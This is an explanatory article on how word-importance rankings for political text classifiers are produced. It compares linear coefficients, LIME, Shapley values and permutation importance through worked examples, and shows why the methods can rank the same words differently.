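# Word-importance rankings from perturbation-based explanations of political text classifiers

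## What does a list of important words say about a text classifier?

A word-importance ranking lists words in order of how much each one matters to a text classifier, a model that assigns a document to a class, usually by giving each class a probability. Researchers train such classifiers to tell left from right, partisan news from neutral news, or a president's supporters from his opponents, and then publish the highest-ranked words. They do this partly to check that the model behaves sensibly and partly because the words look like a finding about politics. Many rankings come from perturbation, in which a program deletes or shuffles words in the input and records how the classifier's output or accuracy changes. Others are calculated directly from the classifier's internal values, but the two kinds look the same in print.

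A typical list appears in *Text and author-level political inference using heterogeneous knowledge representations*, by da Silva and Paraboni (2022), who trained classifiers to separate hyperpartisan news (extremely one-sided news, of the left or the right) from neutral news. In one of their datasets each article took its label from its publisher. The ranking for the hyperpartisan class in that dataset begins and ends like this:

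| Word | Weight |
|---|---|
| window | 6.02 |
| bush | 5.585 |
| mr | 5.542 |
| … | … |
| california | −5.629 |
| albuquerque | −6.268 |
| ap | −6.921 |

The weights, such as 6.02, look much more like the coefficients of a linear model than what Da Silva and Paraboni say they are, which is the change in the evaluation score when a word is shuffled. The two measure different things in different units. Their evaluation scores, such as accuracy, run from 0 to 1, so shuffling a word could not lower one by six. Reading the weights as percentage points would explain their size, but a companion list, for articles that people labelled one by one, also has a row called BIAS. This is the software's name for a constant that belongs to no word, and shuffling a constant across documents changes nothing.

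### From a text to a score

A program first splits a document into tokens, which may be words, parts of words or punctuation marks. The simplest classifiers then reduce the document to a bag of words, a record of which words it contains and how often, but not in what order. "The court heard the senator" and "the senator heard the court" both give a bag containing "the" twice and "court", "heard" and "senator" once each.

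Raw counts give a lot of room to words like "the". TF-IDF is a common remedy: it scales a word's count up if the word is frequent in the document and rare in the collection. The reasoning, in scikit-learn's *sklearn.feature_extraction.text.TfidfTransformer*, a documentation page for a widely used Python library, is that very frequent tokens are less informative than tokens found in a small fraction of the documents. By default the count is multiplied by ln((1 + n)/(1 + d)) + 1, where n is the number of documents and d is the number that contain the word. (The formula is in OCaml's *Transform a count matrix to a normalized tf or tf-idf representation*, a port of the same documentation.)

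Suppose a collection has 1,000 documents, and "the" occurs in all of them and "communists" in nine. The multiplier is 1 for "the" and about 5.6 for "communists", so one use of "communists" counts almost as much as six uses of "the". The default settings then divide all the values in a document by the same number so that their squares add up to 1. In an article with several hundred different words, most values are then well below 0.1.

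A linear classifier turns these values into a score. It multiplies each feature (here, a word's count or TF-IDF value) by a coefficient, adds up the products, and adds one more number, the intercept or bias:

z = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b

The x's are the features, the w's are the coefficients and b is the intercept. In logistic regression, the most common linear classifier for text, z is the log odds of the class, ln(p/(1 − p)), where p is the class's probability. With more than two classes, each word has one coefficient per class, and the classifier picks the class with the highest score (O'Connor, 2024, *Logistic Regression for Text Classification*).

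In *Logistic Regression and Text Classification*, Jurafsky and Martin (2025) work through a film review with six features. The review has three positive words (coefficient 2.5), two negative words (−5.0), three first- and second-person pronouns (0.5) and a log length of 4.19 (0.7). The other two features are the presence of "no" (−1.2), which counts as 1 because the review contains it, and the presence of an exclamation mark (2.0), which counts as 0 because the review has none. Multiplying each value by its coefficient and adding the results to the intercept of 0.1 gives 0.833, which corresponds to a probability of 0.70 that the review is positive.

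A coefficient is a rate, so a feature's effect on a document depends on how much of the feature the document contains. In a ranking by coefficient, the exclamation mark would come third, but it contributed nothing to this review's score. Length would come fifth, yet it added 2.93, more than anything except the positive and negative words.

The effect of a weight depends just as much on the scale of the features. If the weight of 6.02 for "window" is a logistic regression coefficient on raw counts, each occurrence of the word multiplies the odds of "hyperpartisan" by about 410. If the features are TF-IDF values and "window" has a value of 0.05 in some article, the same weight raises the odds there by about 35 percent. Jurafsky and Martin recommend rescaling features to comparable ranges when their ranges differ greatly.

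The intercept, which is the score of a document in which every feature is zero, can outweigh all the words together, so a reader who sees only the highlighted words can miss a large part of the calculation. ELI5's *Debugging scikit-learn text classification pipeline*, a tutorial for the software that da Silva and Paraboni used, trains a logistic regression on posts from four internet discussion groups, about atheism, Christianity, medicine and computer graphics. In one post, about kidney stones, the words add 1.743 to the score for atheism, but the intercept is −10.453 and the total is −8.709. For medicine, the words add 8.958 and the intercept is −5.013, which gives medicine the highest score.

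The tutorial can print such a table because a bag of words and a linear model together give each word one coefficient per class. A transformer, the kind of neural network behind most current language models, does not. Da Silva and Paraboni fed the first 300 tokens of each document to a transformer called BERT, which produced 768 numbers for every token. Those numbers depend on the surrounding tokens, so "bush" gets different numbers in "President Bush" and "bush fire", and further layers of the network combine them before any class gets a probability. As a result, none of the network's millions of coefficients is the coefficient of "bush". To rank words for such a model, researchers usually change the text and observe how the output changes, without examining the model's internals.

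### Four numbers under one heading

The heading "weight" can stand over any of the following:

| Number | What it is | Unit |
|---|---|---|
| A linear model's own coefficient | The change in the classifier's score when the word's feature value rises by one | Score (log odds, in logistic regression) per unit of count or TF-IDF |
| A local surrogate's coefficient | The effect of the word's presence in one document, as estimated by a simple model that imitates the classifier | The output it imitates, usually a probability; log odds in some software |
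| A Shapley value | The word's average contribution to the output, over all orders in which the document's words could be added | Probability or log odds |
| A permutation importance | The fall in accuracy, or another score, after shuffling the word's values across documents | Points of that score |

ELI5's show_weights command prints a linear classifier's coefficients, and ELI5's *Permutation Importance* uses the same command to print falls in accuracy, which makes the two easy to confuse.

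The signs also mean different things. A positive coefficient pushes documents towards a class, and a positive Shapley value pushes up the output for one document. scikit-learn's *Permutation feature importance* defines a permutation importance as the model's score on intact data minus its average score on shuffled data. A positive value for "guns" would mean that the model does worse without the information in that word, but it would not show whether the word pushes documents left or right. A negative value would mean that the model did slightly better with the word shuffled.

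A surrogate model's coefficients can easily be mistaken for the classifier's own. LIME, the best-known method of this type, deletes random words from one document and fits a weighted linear surrogate to the classifier's responses. *Comparing Feature Importance and Rule Extraction for Interpretability on Text Data* (2022) applies it to classifiers that take TF-IDF values. The surrogate uses only the presence or absence of each word, not those values. A deletion removes every occurrence of a word at once, so a word that appears ten times in a document still gets a single coefficient. The surrogate also learns from the classifier's outputs and never from the true labels, as ELI5's *TextExplainer*, a guide to that library's version of LIME, points out. LIME therefore explains a wrong prediction as readily as a right one. Permutation importance, by contrast, needs the true labels when accuracy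 is the score.

### One prediction or the whole model

A local explanation accounts for one prediction, while a global explanation describes the model's behaviour over a collection of texts. ELI5's *Overview* gives a separate command for each. The two can rank the same model's features differently. In the film review above, the exclamation mark ranks above length by coefficient but below it by contribution to that review.

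LIME and Shapley values are calculated for one text at a time. *PLEX* (2025), for instance, presents them sentence by sentence, with red lines for words that push towards the class and blue lines for words that push away from it. Publishing a list for a whole corpus therefore requires choosing a way to combine them. *Empirical analysis of binding precedent efficiency in Brazilian Supreme Court* (2024) took the five words with the highest LIME coefficients in each document, then reported the five that made this top five most often for each precedent, with the percentage of documents in which each did. That percentage is a fifth kind of number, and it leaves out any word that came sixth in every document, even though such a word mattered in all of them.

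### Stable and wrong

"Reliability" can refer to either stability or faithfulness. Stability is how little an explanation changes when something that should not matter changes, such as the random seed, the number that fixes a program's random choices. Faithfulness is how well an explanation reflects what the classifier's output depends on. LIME can be unstable because it deletes words at random, and *When Explanations Cannot Be Read* (2026) notes its documented instability across repeated runs. Fixing the seed gives everyone who repeats the run on the same classifier and document the same list, but that list still depends on the seed chosen.

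Getting the same list every time doesn't show that the list describes the classifier, since a program that ranked a document's words alphabetically would be just as consistent. ELI5's guide, for example, trains a classifier on fragments of four or five characters instead of words, and it puts 88 percent of test posts in the right group. LIME, with a fixed seed, explains the classification of the kidney-stone post as a set of highlighted words. The explanation looks reasonable, and the surrogate's predictions match the classifier's on 92 percent of a held-out set of distorted texts, with more weight given to texts closer to the original. Yet the classifier has no features for whole words. In a noisier run that deleted single characters, only the first part of "medication" mattered. Someone who trusted the word list would expect "medicated" to have no effect because it is a different word,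 but it shares most of the relevant fragments and would probably count for nearly as much.

The good fit does not rule out this problem, because the surrogate's test texts had the same flaw as its training texts. Both were made by removing whole words, so fragments hardly ever changed on their own. The same guide describes a failure that is easier to catch. An artificial classifier picks "medicine" if the document has an odd length or contains "medication". LIME finds "medication" and misses the rule about length, but the surrogate's agreement with the classifier drops to 79 percent, which signals that the explanation may be unreliable.

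### Three claims a reader may draw

Someone who sees "communists" near the top of a list may conclude that the model used the word in a particular prediction, that it relies on the word in general, or that one political camp favours the word. The first claim is about a document, the second about the model, and the third about a population of writers, so evidence for one is not evidence for the others.

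The direct way to test whether a word affected a single prediction is to change it in that document and run the classifier again. ELI5 does this with another classifier and the kidney-stone post. Deleting "recall", "kidney", "stones", "medication", "pain" and "tech" lowers the probability of medicine from 0.995 to 0.376, so those words together mattered, but this doesn't show whether "recall" did. Deleting words one at a time can make an important word look unimportant, since "stones" may make up for a missing "kidney".

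Measuring how much a classifier relies on a word in general requires many documents, preferably ones the model did not see in training. A linear model's coefficient gives a word's effect where it occurs, but a word with a huge coefficient that occurs in only three documents has little to do with the model's overall performance. In the ELI5 tutorial, the top words for the atheism group are "mathew" (1.991) and "keith" (1.925), ahead of "atheism" (1.834). The tutorial attributes such names to email parts and other peculiarities of the dataset. Removing headers and footers from all the posts and retraining lowered accuracy from 0.891 to 0.852. This is good evidence that headers and footers held useful clues, but according to ELI5's page on permutation importance, retraining without a feature shows what may matter in a dataset, not what matters to a particular trained model. Measuring how much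 the original classifier relied on the headers would require removing them from the test posts only, without retraining.

Readers are unlikely to conclude from the atheism list that atheists like the name "Mathew", but a similar mistake is harder to spot with political words. "Ap" and "albuquerque" are at the neutral end of da Silva and Paraboni's list, most likely because the names of a news agency and a city identify publishers that were labeled neutral. "Mr" is third from the top in that list and last in the companion list, although both rank words for the same class, "hyperpartisan". At most one of those positions can describe how hyperpartisan writers in general use "mr", and perhaps neither does.

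Evidence about a group has to come from the group's texts. Much of it can be gathered without a classifier, by counting how often each side uses the word across many outlets or authors, on the same topics and in the same period. Tests with human readers can also help, but they measure something broader than the importance of a single word. A study of American cable news, reposted on HackerNoon, ranks 2,000 two-word phrases by their logistic regression coefficients, with Fox News on one side and CNN and MSNBC on the other. College students who read 80-word transcript snippets guessed the right side 73 to 78 percent of the time. The snippets clearly carry information about the network, but the students judged whole snippets, so their success does not confirm any one phrase's place in the ranking.

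## How do LIME and SHAP turn deleted words into weights?

Deleting a word and rerunning the classifier gives one number, the change in the output. LIME and SHAP delete many combinations of words and reduce the outputs to one weight per word. They do this in different ways, so they can give the same word different weights even when both calculations are correct. A three-word document is short enough to show the whole calculation.

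In this invented example, a classifier gives the probability that a text comes from the political right. The probability starts at 0.5, rises by 0.3 if "illegal" and "migrants" are both present, and rises by 0.1 if "border" is present. The full document, "illegal migrants border", therefore gets 0.9.

The simplest method is to delete one word at a time and use the drop in the classifier's output as that word's weight. Deleting "illegal" lowers the output from 0.9 to 0.6, so "illegal" gets a weight of 0.3. By the same calculation, "migrants" gets 0.3 and "border" gets 0.1. These weights add up to 0.7, but deleting all three words lowers the output by only 0.4. The method counts the same 0.3 twice because that part of the output depends on "illegal" and "migrants" appearing together.

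The method can also miss words that matter. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) compared LIME with a procedure that removes one word after another in *Why Should I Trust You?*, the paper that introduced LIME. The procedure did badly on decision trees, which classify by a series of yes-or-no questions, because changing a single feature often doesn't change a tree's prediction.

### LIME step by step

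Mardaoui and Garreau (2021), in *An Analysis of LIME for Text Data*, set out what the published LIME software did with a text as of October 2020:

1. Count the different words in the document. Call this number d.
2. Draw a number s between 1 and d, with every number equally likely.
3. Pick s of the different words at random and delete every occurrence of them.
4. Run the classifier on what is left and record the probability of the class.
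5. Give the shortened text a sample weight, which is larger if more of the words are still there.
6. Do steps 2 to 5 again until there are 5,000 shortened texts (the default).
7. Fit a linear surrogate model that predicts the recorded probabilities from the presence or absence of each word. Errors on texts with a large sample weight count for more.

The LIME weights are the surrogate's coefficients. They differ from the sample weights in step 5, which are assigned to the shortened texts and never appear in the published list.

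Because of step 2, the average sample has lost about half its words. In a document with 100 different words, LIME is as likely to delete 90 of them as to delete one. Most of the samples are therefore texts that nobody would write, which is why *LIME-LLM* (2026) swaps the deletions for fluent rewrites. Whatever makes LIME "local" has to come from the sample weight, which is

exp(−D² / (2ν²))

Here D is the cosine distance between the full document and the shortened one, each represented as a list with a 1 for every word present and a 0 for every word absent. This distance depends only on s/d, the share of words deleted: D = 1 − √(1 − s/d). The bandwidth ν (nu) sets how quickly the sample weight falls as words are deleted. Its default is 0.25. The documentation of lime, the software package by the method's inventors, lists it as 25 because the program multiplies the distance by 100.

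With the default ν, a text that has lost a tenth of its words has a sample weight of 0.98. The weight falls to 0.50 when half the words are removed and to 0.02 when nine tenths are. This neighbourhood is wide, since a text missing half its words still counts half as much as a nearly complete one. Other values of ν can change the results considerably.

The same bandwidth can also give different weights in different papers. The 2016 paper's formula has no 2 in front of the squared bandwidth. *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates* (2026), which deletes whole sentences from prompts instead of words from documents, also leaves out the 2 and sets the bandwidth to 0.25. At the same distance, its sample weights are the squares of the ones above, so a weight of 0.50 becomes 0.25.

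Step 7 is a weighted ridge regression. It looks for the intercept β₀ and the coefficients β₁ … β_d that make the following sum as small as possible:

Σ πᵢ (yᵢ − β₀ − β₁zᵢ₁ − … − β_d zᵢ_d)² + λ(β₁² + … + β_d²)

For the i-th shortened text, πᵢ is the sample weight, yᵢ is the classifier's output, and each of zᵢ₁ to zᵢ_d is 1 if its word is present and 0 if it is absent. The last term is a penalty that pulls the coefficients towards zero. Mardaoui and Garreau note that the penalty has little effect at the default λ = 1 when a document has a few dozen different words, because 5,000 samples outweigh it.

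### The three-word document in LIME

The document allows eight texts, counting the full one and the empty one. The last column gives the output of the surrogate that fits best on average, that is, with an unlimited number of samples and no penalty:

| Words left | Chance per draw | Sample weight | Classifier | Surrogate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| illegal, migrants, border | 0 | – | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| illegal, migrants | 1/9 | 0.76 | 0.80 | 0.75 |
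| illegal, border | 1/9 | 0.76 | 0.60 | 0.62 |
| migrants, border | 1/9 | 0.76 | 0.60 | 0.62 |
| illegal | 1/9 | 0.24 | 0.50 | 0.58 |
| migrants | 1/9 | 0.24 | 0.50 | 0.58 |
| border | 1/9 | 0.24 | 0.60 | 0.45 |
| none | 1/3 | 0.0003 | 0.50 | 0.40 |

The surrogate behind that column is

0.401 + 0.176 × illegal + 0.176 × migrants + 0.047 × border

where each word stands for 1 if it is present and 0 if it is not. So LIME's expected weights are about 0.18, 0.18 and 0.05. Any real run draws a finite number of samples and lands a little to one side of these values. (The software also puts the original document in as its first sample, which makes almost no difference among 5,000.)

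LIME gives "border" a weight below 0.1, although the word adds exactly 0.1 to the output wherever it occurs. Mardaoui and Garreau proved that LIME's expected weights for the sum of two models are the sums of its weights for each model, so we can find the cause by splitting the example into two models. For a model that only adds 0.1 for "border", LIME correctly gives 0.1 to "border" and zero to the other words. For a model that only adds 0.3 for the pair, LIME gives 0.176 to "illegal", 0.176 to "migrants" and −0.053 to "border".

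The negative number comes from the three texts with the largest sample weights. The classifier adds the 0.3 in only one of them, "illegal migrants", which is also the only one without "border". A surrogate with one coefficient per word has no term for two words appearing together, so it attributes part of the 0.3 to the absence of "border". The effect is large here because the document is tiny. According to Mardaoui and Garreau's formulas, the effect on a word outside the pair shrinks as the number of different words grows. In a document with several hundred different words, "border" would keep almost all of its 0.1 and the other two words would get about 0.19 each.

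A printed explanation rarely includes every word. In the 2016 LIME paper, the user chooses a length K, and the program picks K words with the lasso, a regression whose penalty sets many coefficients to zero. It then fits the coefficients of those words by least squares. The current package shows ten words by default. For lists of up to six, it adds words to the surrogate one by one. For longer lists, it fits all the words at once and keeps those with the largest weights, positive or negative. Mardaoui and Garreau leave this selection out of their analysis, so their results describe the full set of weights, not the shortened list that readers normally see.

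The time needed to explain a prediction depends on the classifier's speed, not on the size of its training collection. In 2016 Ribeiro and colleagues could explain a prediction by a random forest of 1,000 decision trees in under three seconds on a laptop. But each document needs its own 5,000 runs of the classifier, so a word list for 1,000 news articles requires five million runs.

### What the fit score measures

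The lime package returns a fit score, R², with each explanation. The score compares the surrogate's total squared error, calculated using the sample weights, with that of a model that always predicts the average output. A score of 1 means the surrogate reproduces the classifier's outputs exactly, and 0 means it does no better than the average.

In the three-word example, R² is about 0.65. More samples would not raise it, because three separate coefficients cannot reproduce the effect of the pair. The package also returns the surrogate's prediction for the original document, which is a useful second check. Here the surrogate gives 0.80 and the classifier gives 0.90. The document's words raise the classifier's output by 0.4, so the explanation misses a quarter of that increase.

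R² has a weakness as a test because the program calculates it on the same shortened texts it used to fit the surrogate. Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2022), in *Which Explanation Should I Choose?*, point out that standard practice in machine learning is to hold some data back for testing. They knew of no LIME software that did so, and they warn that a surrogate can fit chance patterns in a small sample. The risk is greater for long documents, because the surrogate has more coefficients to fit.

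### ELI5's version

At least one implementation does hold data back: TextExplainer, ELI5's version of LIME. It also deletes words 5,000 times by default, but it differs from the lime package in almost every other step:

| | lime | TextExplainer |
|---|---|---|
| Surrogate | Linear regression on the probability | A classifier (logistic regression) |
| Unit of the weights | Probability | Log odds |
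| Features | Single words | Words and pairs of neighbouring words |
| Deletions | Every occurrence of a word | About 70% of samples: single occurrences; 30%: every occurrence |
| Sample weight | Exponential formula with ν | Cosine similarity itself |
| Fit scores | R² on the fitting samples | Accuracy and divergence on a held-out 30% |

These defaults are in ELI5's source code, and a user can change most of them. In the three-word document, they give a text with two words left a sample weight of 0.82 in TextExplainer, compared with 0.76 in lime. A text with one word left has a weight of 0.58 in TextExplainer and 0.24 in lime, so heavily cut texts have much more influence in TextExplainer.

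The word pairs matter even more, because TextExplainer's surrogate has a feature for "illegal migrants" that is present only when both words are, so the pair can have its own weight. This works because the two words are next to each other. If the document said "migrants who are illegal", no pair of neighbouring words would match the classifier's rule.

TextExplainer reports two measures of how well the surrogate fits the classifier. Accuracy is how often the surrogate's label matches the classifier's. Kullback–Leibler divergence measures how far the surrogate's probabilities are from the classifier's, with 0 for a perfect match. For the kidney-stone post, which the classifier gave a 99.5 percent probability of being about medicine, ELI5 reports an accuracy of 0.986 and a divergence of 0.020.

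Accuracy can be high for a trivial reason. In another run, on the classifier that uses fragments of words, the program changed at most three characters of the post at a time. Accuracy rose to 0.999, but the divergence was 0.71. The classifier still labelled nearly every altered text as medicine, so a surrogate could do well by always predicting medicine. ELI5's *LIME*, another page of the same documentation, adds that a score can look good because the sample weights are tiny for most texts, which leaves a neighbourhood too small to be interesting.

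Two surrogates can also fit about equally well and give different lists, because the fit score measures only how closely a surrogate's predictions match the classifier's on the shortened texts. When the ELI5 guide replaces the logistic regression with a decision tree limited to two splits in a row, the tree uses only "kidney" (0.546) and "pain" (0.454). Its accuracy is 0.984, practically the same as the logistic regression's, and its divergence is a little worse at 0.038. Someone who saw only the tree's list would think that "stones" and "medication" did not matter.

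### Shapley values

Lloyd Shapley proposed the Shapley value in game theory in 1953 as a way to divide a group's winnings among its members. For a text, the words are the members and the classifier's output is the winnings. If the words are added to an empty document one at a time, in some order, each word's credit is the change in the output when it is added. Its Shapley value is its average credit over all possible orders.

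Three words can be added in six orders. "Illegal" raises the output by 0.3 in the three orders where "migrants" is already there, and by 0 in the other three. Its Shapley value is the average over all six orders, 0.15, and "migrants" has the same value. "Border" adds 0.1 in every order, so its Shapley value is 0.1.

With more words it is easier to go through sets of words than through orders. The formula for word i is

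φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d! ] × [ f(S ∪ {i}) − f(S) ]

The sum runs over every set S of words that does not include i, and |S| is the number of words in S. f(S) is the classifier's output when only the words in S are present. The first bracket is the fraction of all orderings of the words in which exactly the words in S come before i, and the second is the change in the output when word i is added to S.

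For "illegal", four sets can come first:

| Words already there | Share of orders | Change when "illegal" arrives |
|---|---|---|
| none | 1/3 | 0 |
| migrants | 1/6 | 0.3 |
| border | 1/6 | 0 |
| migrants, border | 1/3 | 0.3 |

Multiplying across and adding up gives 0.05 + 0.10 = 0.15, as before. One-at-a-time deletion uses only the last row.

Lundberg and Lee (2017), who introduced SHAP in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, argue for this average from three properties. Local accuracy means that the weights plus a base value equal the classifier's output for the document. Missingness means that anything absent from the document gets a weight of zero. Consistency means that if a classifier changes so that a word contributes at least as much as before in every combination, the word's weight must not fall. They show that, among methods that give each word one weight and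 add the weights up, only Shapley values have all three properties.

The three-word document has a base value of 0.5, which is the output for an empty text. Adding the SHAP weights to it gives the classifier's prediction: 0.5 + 0.15 + 0.15 + 0.10 = 0.90. LIME's surrogate gives 0.80, so it fails on local accuracy, the requirement that an explanation add up to the prediction. This is a defect for a reader who wants to divide the prediction among the words, but it matters less to one who only wants to know which word ranks first.

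Lundberg and Lee also asked people to divide credit themselves. In one story, a sickness score was 5 for a patient with only a fever or only a cough, 2 for a patient with both, and 0 for a patient with neither. Participants divided the score of 2 between the two symptoms. The Shapley values are 1 and 1. One-at-a-time deletion would give −3 and −3, because removing either symptom raises the score from 2 to 5. The most common answer among 30 people was much closer to the Shapley values than to the values from the other methods tested, including LIME. This is some evidence that Shapley values match people's sense of fair credit, although −3 is also a correct answer if the question is what happens when one symptom goes away.

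### Kernel SHAP

The exact calculation needs the classifier's output for every combination of words. Three words have 8 combinations, 20 words have more than a million, and a news article has far too many to try. Kernel SHAP, which Lundberg and Lee introduced in the same paper, estimates the Shapley values with LIME's own machinery. It deletes random sets of words, runs the classifier, and fits a weighted linear surrogate without a penalty. For a text that keeps k of the d words, the sample weight is

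(d − 1) / [ C(d, k) × k × (d − k) ]

where C(d, k) is the number of ways to choose k words out of d. Lundberg and Lee proved that the coefficients are exactly the Shapley values if the regression uses every possible combination with these weights.

For the full document and the empty one, the formula divides by zero and the sample weight is infinite, so the surrogate must match the classifier exactly on both. In the three-word example, the intercept must therefore be 0.5 and the three word weights must add up to 0.4. The six texts in between all have the same sample weight, 1/3, so ordinary least squares can find the word weights within these constraints. If "illegal" and "migrants" each get a, "border" must get 0.4 − 2a, and the squared error is smallest at a = 0.15. This gives "illegal" and "migrants" 0.15 each and "border" 0.10, without going through any of the orders.

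LIME and Kernel SHAP weight samples very differently in longer documents. For a document with 100 different words, Kernel SHAP gives a text with one word left the same weight as a text with one word missing. LIME gives the nearly complete text a weight of almost 1 and the nearly empty one 0.0015. Kernel SHAP gives little weight to texts with about half their words left. All the possible texts with 50 words left have a combined weight of 0.04, compared with 1 for the hundred texts with a single word left.

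*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a taxonomy of these methods, treats Kernel SHAP as a special case of LIME's general recipe but notes that LIME's usual sample weights do not satisfy the Shapley axioms. A program can also build the weights into the sampling. For text classification, *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2026) draws sets of words with probabilities taken from the weighting formula and then fits an unweighted regression.

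Several details of the software affect a published list:

- **The number of runs.** The documentation of SHAP, the library by that name, sets the default at twice the number of features plus 2,048. That is far below the number of combinations in most texts, so the weights are estimates and vary with the sample.
- **The number of words.** Since version 0.47.0 the Kernel SHAP program keeps only ten features by default. Those ten still have to add up to the full difference between the output and the base value, so they absorb whatever the other words contributed.
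- **The meaning of "missing".** Kernel SHAP replaces a missing feature with the values it takes in a background dataset that the user supplies. If the background is all zeros, this amounts to deleting the word. If it consists of real documents, the comparison is with those documents and the base value changes too.

For classifiers that read raw text, the SHAP library has a tool that replaces hidden words with a mask token or three dots, according to its documentation. This can change the output differently from deleting the words and closing the gap. The library also offers Partition SHAP, which hides words in nested groups and calculates Owen values, a version of Shapley values for members of groups. The two agree for linear models, according to SHAP's page on the method, but may differ for other models. A table headed "SHAP values" may contain either, so a careful paper names the program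 and its settings.

### Why three correct calculations differ

These are the results for "illegal migrants border":

| Method | illegal | migrants | border | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deleting one word at a time | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.70 |
| Shapley values | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.10 | 0.40 |
| LIME (expected) | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.05 | 0.40 |

LIME's sum is also 0.40, but its surrogate starts from 0.401 and not from 0.5, which is why it ends up at 0.80.

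Han and colleagues show that all three methods fit a linear model, called a surrogate, to the classifier's behaviour near one document, but differ in which altered texts count and by how much. One-at-a-time deletion uses only texts with a single word missing. LIME uses texts with any number of words missing and counts those that keep most of their words more heavily, while Kernel SHAP requires its surrogate to match the classifier exactly on the full and empty texts. The classifier's rule about the pair does not fit into three separate weights, so every surrogate is wrong on some texts even when calculated correctly, and those texts differ between methods. In the example, LIME's surrogate is close on most texts with two words left but 0.10 too low on the original document. Kernel SHAP's surrogate is exact on the original but 0.15 too high on "illegal border", "migrants border", "illegal"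 and "migrants".

The three methods can produce different rankings as well as different numbers, even though the order of the words is the same in all three rows. Suppose that "border" adds 0.2 to the output instead of 0.1. One-at-a-time deletion then gives 0.30, 0.30 and 0.20, and LIME gives 0.18, 0.18 and 0.15, so both still rank "border" last. The Shapley values are 0.15, 0.15 and 0.20, which puts "border" first.

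Lundberg and Lee (2016) found larger disagreements in *An unexpected unity among methods for interpreting model predictions*, an earlier version of their argument. They compared LIME's exponential sample weights with the Shapley weights on two decision trees. For a tree that used 3 of 100 features, the size of the features' weights changed noticeably. For a tree that used all 10 of its features, some features counted in favour of a prediction under one scheme and against it under the other.

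Han and colleagues also proved that no explanation can be best for every choice of altered texts. If a simple surrogate fits one set of altered texts well, there is always another set on which its worst error is at least as large as the gap between the classifier and the best simple model. Which of the three rows is right therefore depends on which changes to the text matter to the reader. Deleting a single word shows an editor what happens if she cuts it, while dividing up the whole 0.4 requires Shapley values.

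The three methods agree if the classifier adds up a separate effect for each word. If "illegal" and "migrants" each added 0.15 on their own, all three methods would return 0.15, 0.15 and 0.10. So a gap between two methods on the same document is a sign that one word's effect depends on the other words present, provided that the samples are large enough to rule out chance and both methods remove words in the same way.

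### What LIME returns for a linear model

Sparse logistic regressions and decision trees are a good test for LIME because the features they use are known. Ribeiro and colleagues trained both on book and DVD reviews, limiting them to ten features per review. They then checked how many of those features appeared in LIME's explanation. LIME found more than 90 percent of them on average, for both types of classifier and both sets of reviews.

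Mardaoui and Garreau went further and worked out the size of the weights. For a linear model that takes TF-IDF values, a word's LIME weight is approximately

1.36 × coefficient × the word's TF-IDF value in the document

If the model doesn't use a word in the document, that word gets a weight near zero. The derivation assumes that no single word dominates the document and that ν is so large that all samples count equally. But the formula also held in an experiment at the default ν of 0.25, with 100 runs of LIME on a document of 29 different words.

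The constant comes from the rescaling that makes the squares of a document's TF-IDF values add up to 1. When LIME deletes half the words, fewer squares make up that total, so the values of the remaining words rise. Each word therefore has a bigger effect in the shortened texts than in the original. Kernel SHAP can avoid this by changing the TF-IDF values directly, one feature at a time, without rescaling the rest. For a linear model with independent features, Lundberg and Lee give the Shapley value as the coefficient times the difference between the word's value and its average value in the background data. With a background of zeros, that is the coefficient times the value, so the constant is 1.

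The constant is the same for every word, so it doesn't affect the ranking. In a linear model, LIME ranks a document's words by coefficient times value, which is each word's actual contribution to the score. This is good evidence that the method does something sensible, since anyone can check the ranking against the model's own coefficients. It is much weaker evidence that LIME works on a transformer, whose output depends on combinations of words.

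Even for logistic regression, the formula applies only to a linear output, such as the score z, whereas LIME normally explains the probability, which flattens out near 0 and 1. If a classifier assigns a 99 percent probability to a document's predicted class, and deleting most of the words barely changes that probability, every LIME weight will be close to zero, however large the coefficients are.

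The formula also shows why a LIME weight applies to only one document. Suppose "border" has a coefficient of 2 and "amnesty" a coefficient of 3, and "amnesty" has a TF-IDF value of 0.08 in each of two articles. In the first article, "border" has a value of 0.05, and the LIME weights are about 0.14 for "border" and 0.33 for "amnesty". The second article uses "border" more often, so the word's value is 0.15 and its weight is 0.41. It now ranks above "amnesty", even though the model and its coefficients are the same.

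If a classifier scores combinations of words, a word's weight also depends on the other words in the text. LIME gives "illegal" a weight of 0.18 in "illegal migrants border". In "illegal parking border", the same classifier never adds the 0.3, so all three methods give "illegal" a weight of zero.

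## What does shuffling a word across documents measure?

A LIME weight or a Shapley value describes a word in one document, while permutation importance gives the word one number for a whole collection. To calculate that number, a program works on a document-word matrix, a table with a row for each document and a column for each word. The steps are:

1. Run the trained classifier on labelled documents that it did not see in training, and record its score s.
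2. Shuffle the column of one word, j, so that its values land in random rows. Leave the labels and all other columns as they are.
3. Run the same classifier on the altered table and record the new score.
4. Restore the column and repeat steps 2 and 3 until there are K scores.
5. Subtract the average of those K scores from s.

As a formula, the importance of word j is

iⱼ = s − (1/K) Σ sₖⱼ

where sₖⱼ is the score after the k-th shuffle. The formula is in scikit-learn's guide, and the library's default is five shuffles per column, according to the copy of its code in Debian's *_permutation_importance.py*. Shuffling has an advantage over blanking the column, as ELI5 explains: the classifier still gets values from the same distribution as before, so it is less likely to fail for reasons unrelated to the word.

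*Random Forests* (Breiman, 2001) introduced the procedure for classifiers made of many decision trees. Each tree trains on a random draw of the data, so the cases left out can test that tree. Breiman shuffled one variable's values among each tree's left-out cases, ran those cases through the tree, and then pooled the votes of all the trees. He reported the percentage rise in the error rate.

In one of his examples, he trained a forest of 1,000 trees to tell Republican from Democratic members of Congress by their votes on 16 issues, using 435 members. Shuffling vote 4 tripled the error. A forest trained on vote 4 alone had an error of 4.3 percent, about the same as with all 16 votes, so the tripled error must be roughly 13 percent, which is still far better than guessing. Although vote 4 was enough by itself, the other 15 votes made up for most of its loss.

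In *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful*, Fisher, Rudin and Dominici (2018) extended the idea to any prediction model by shuffling the inputs of the whole model instead of those of each tree. Their "model reliance" is the expected error after shuffling divided by the error before it. A value of 1 means no reliance, and 2 means that the error doubles. They also allow the difference in place of the ratio, and the choice affects how large a result looks. If accuracy falls from 0.90 to 0.86, the difference is 0.04, the ratio is 1.4, and Breiman's percentage is 40. If it falls from 0.98 to 0.94, the difference is still 0.04, but the ratio is 3 and the percentage is 200.

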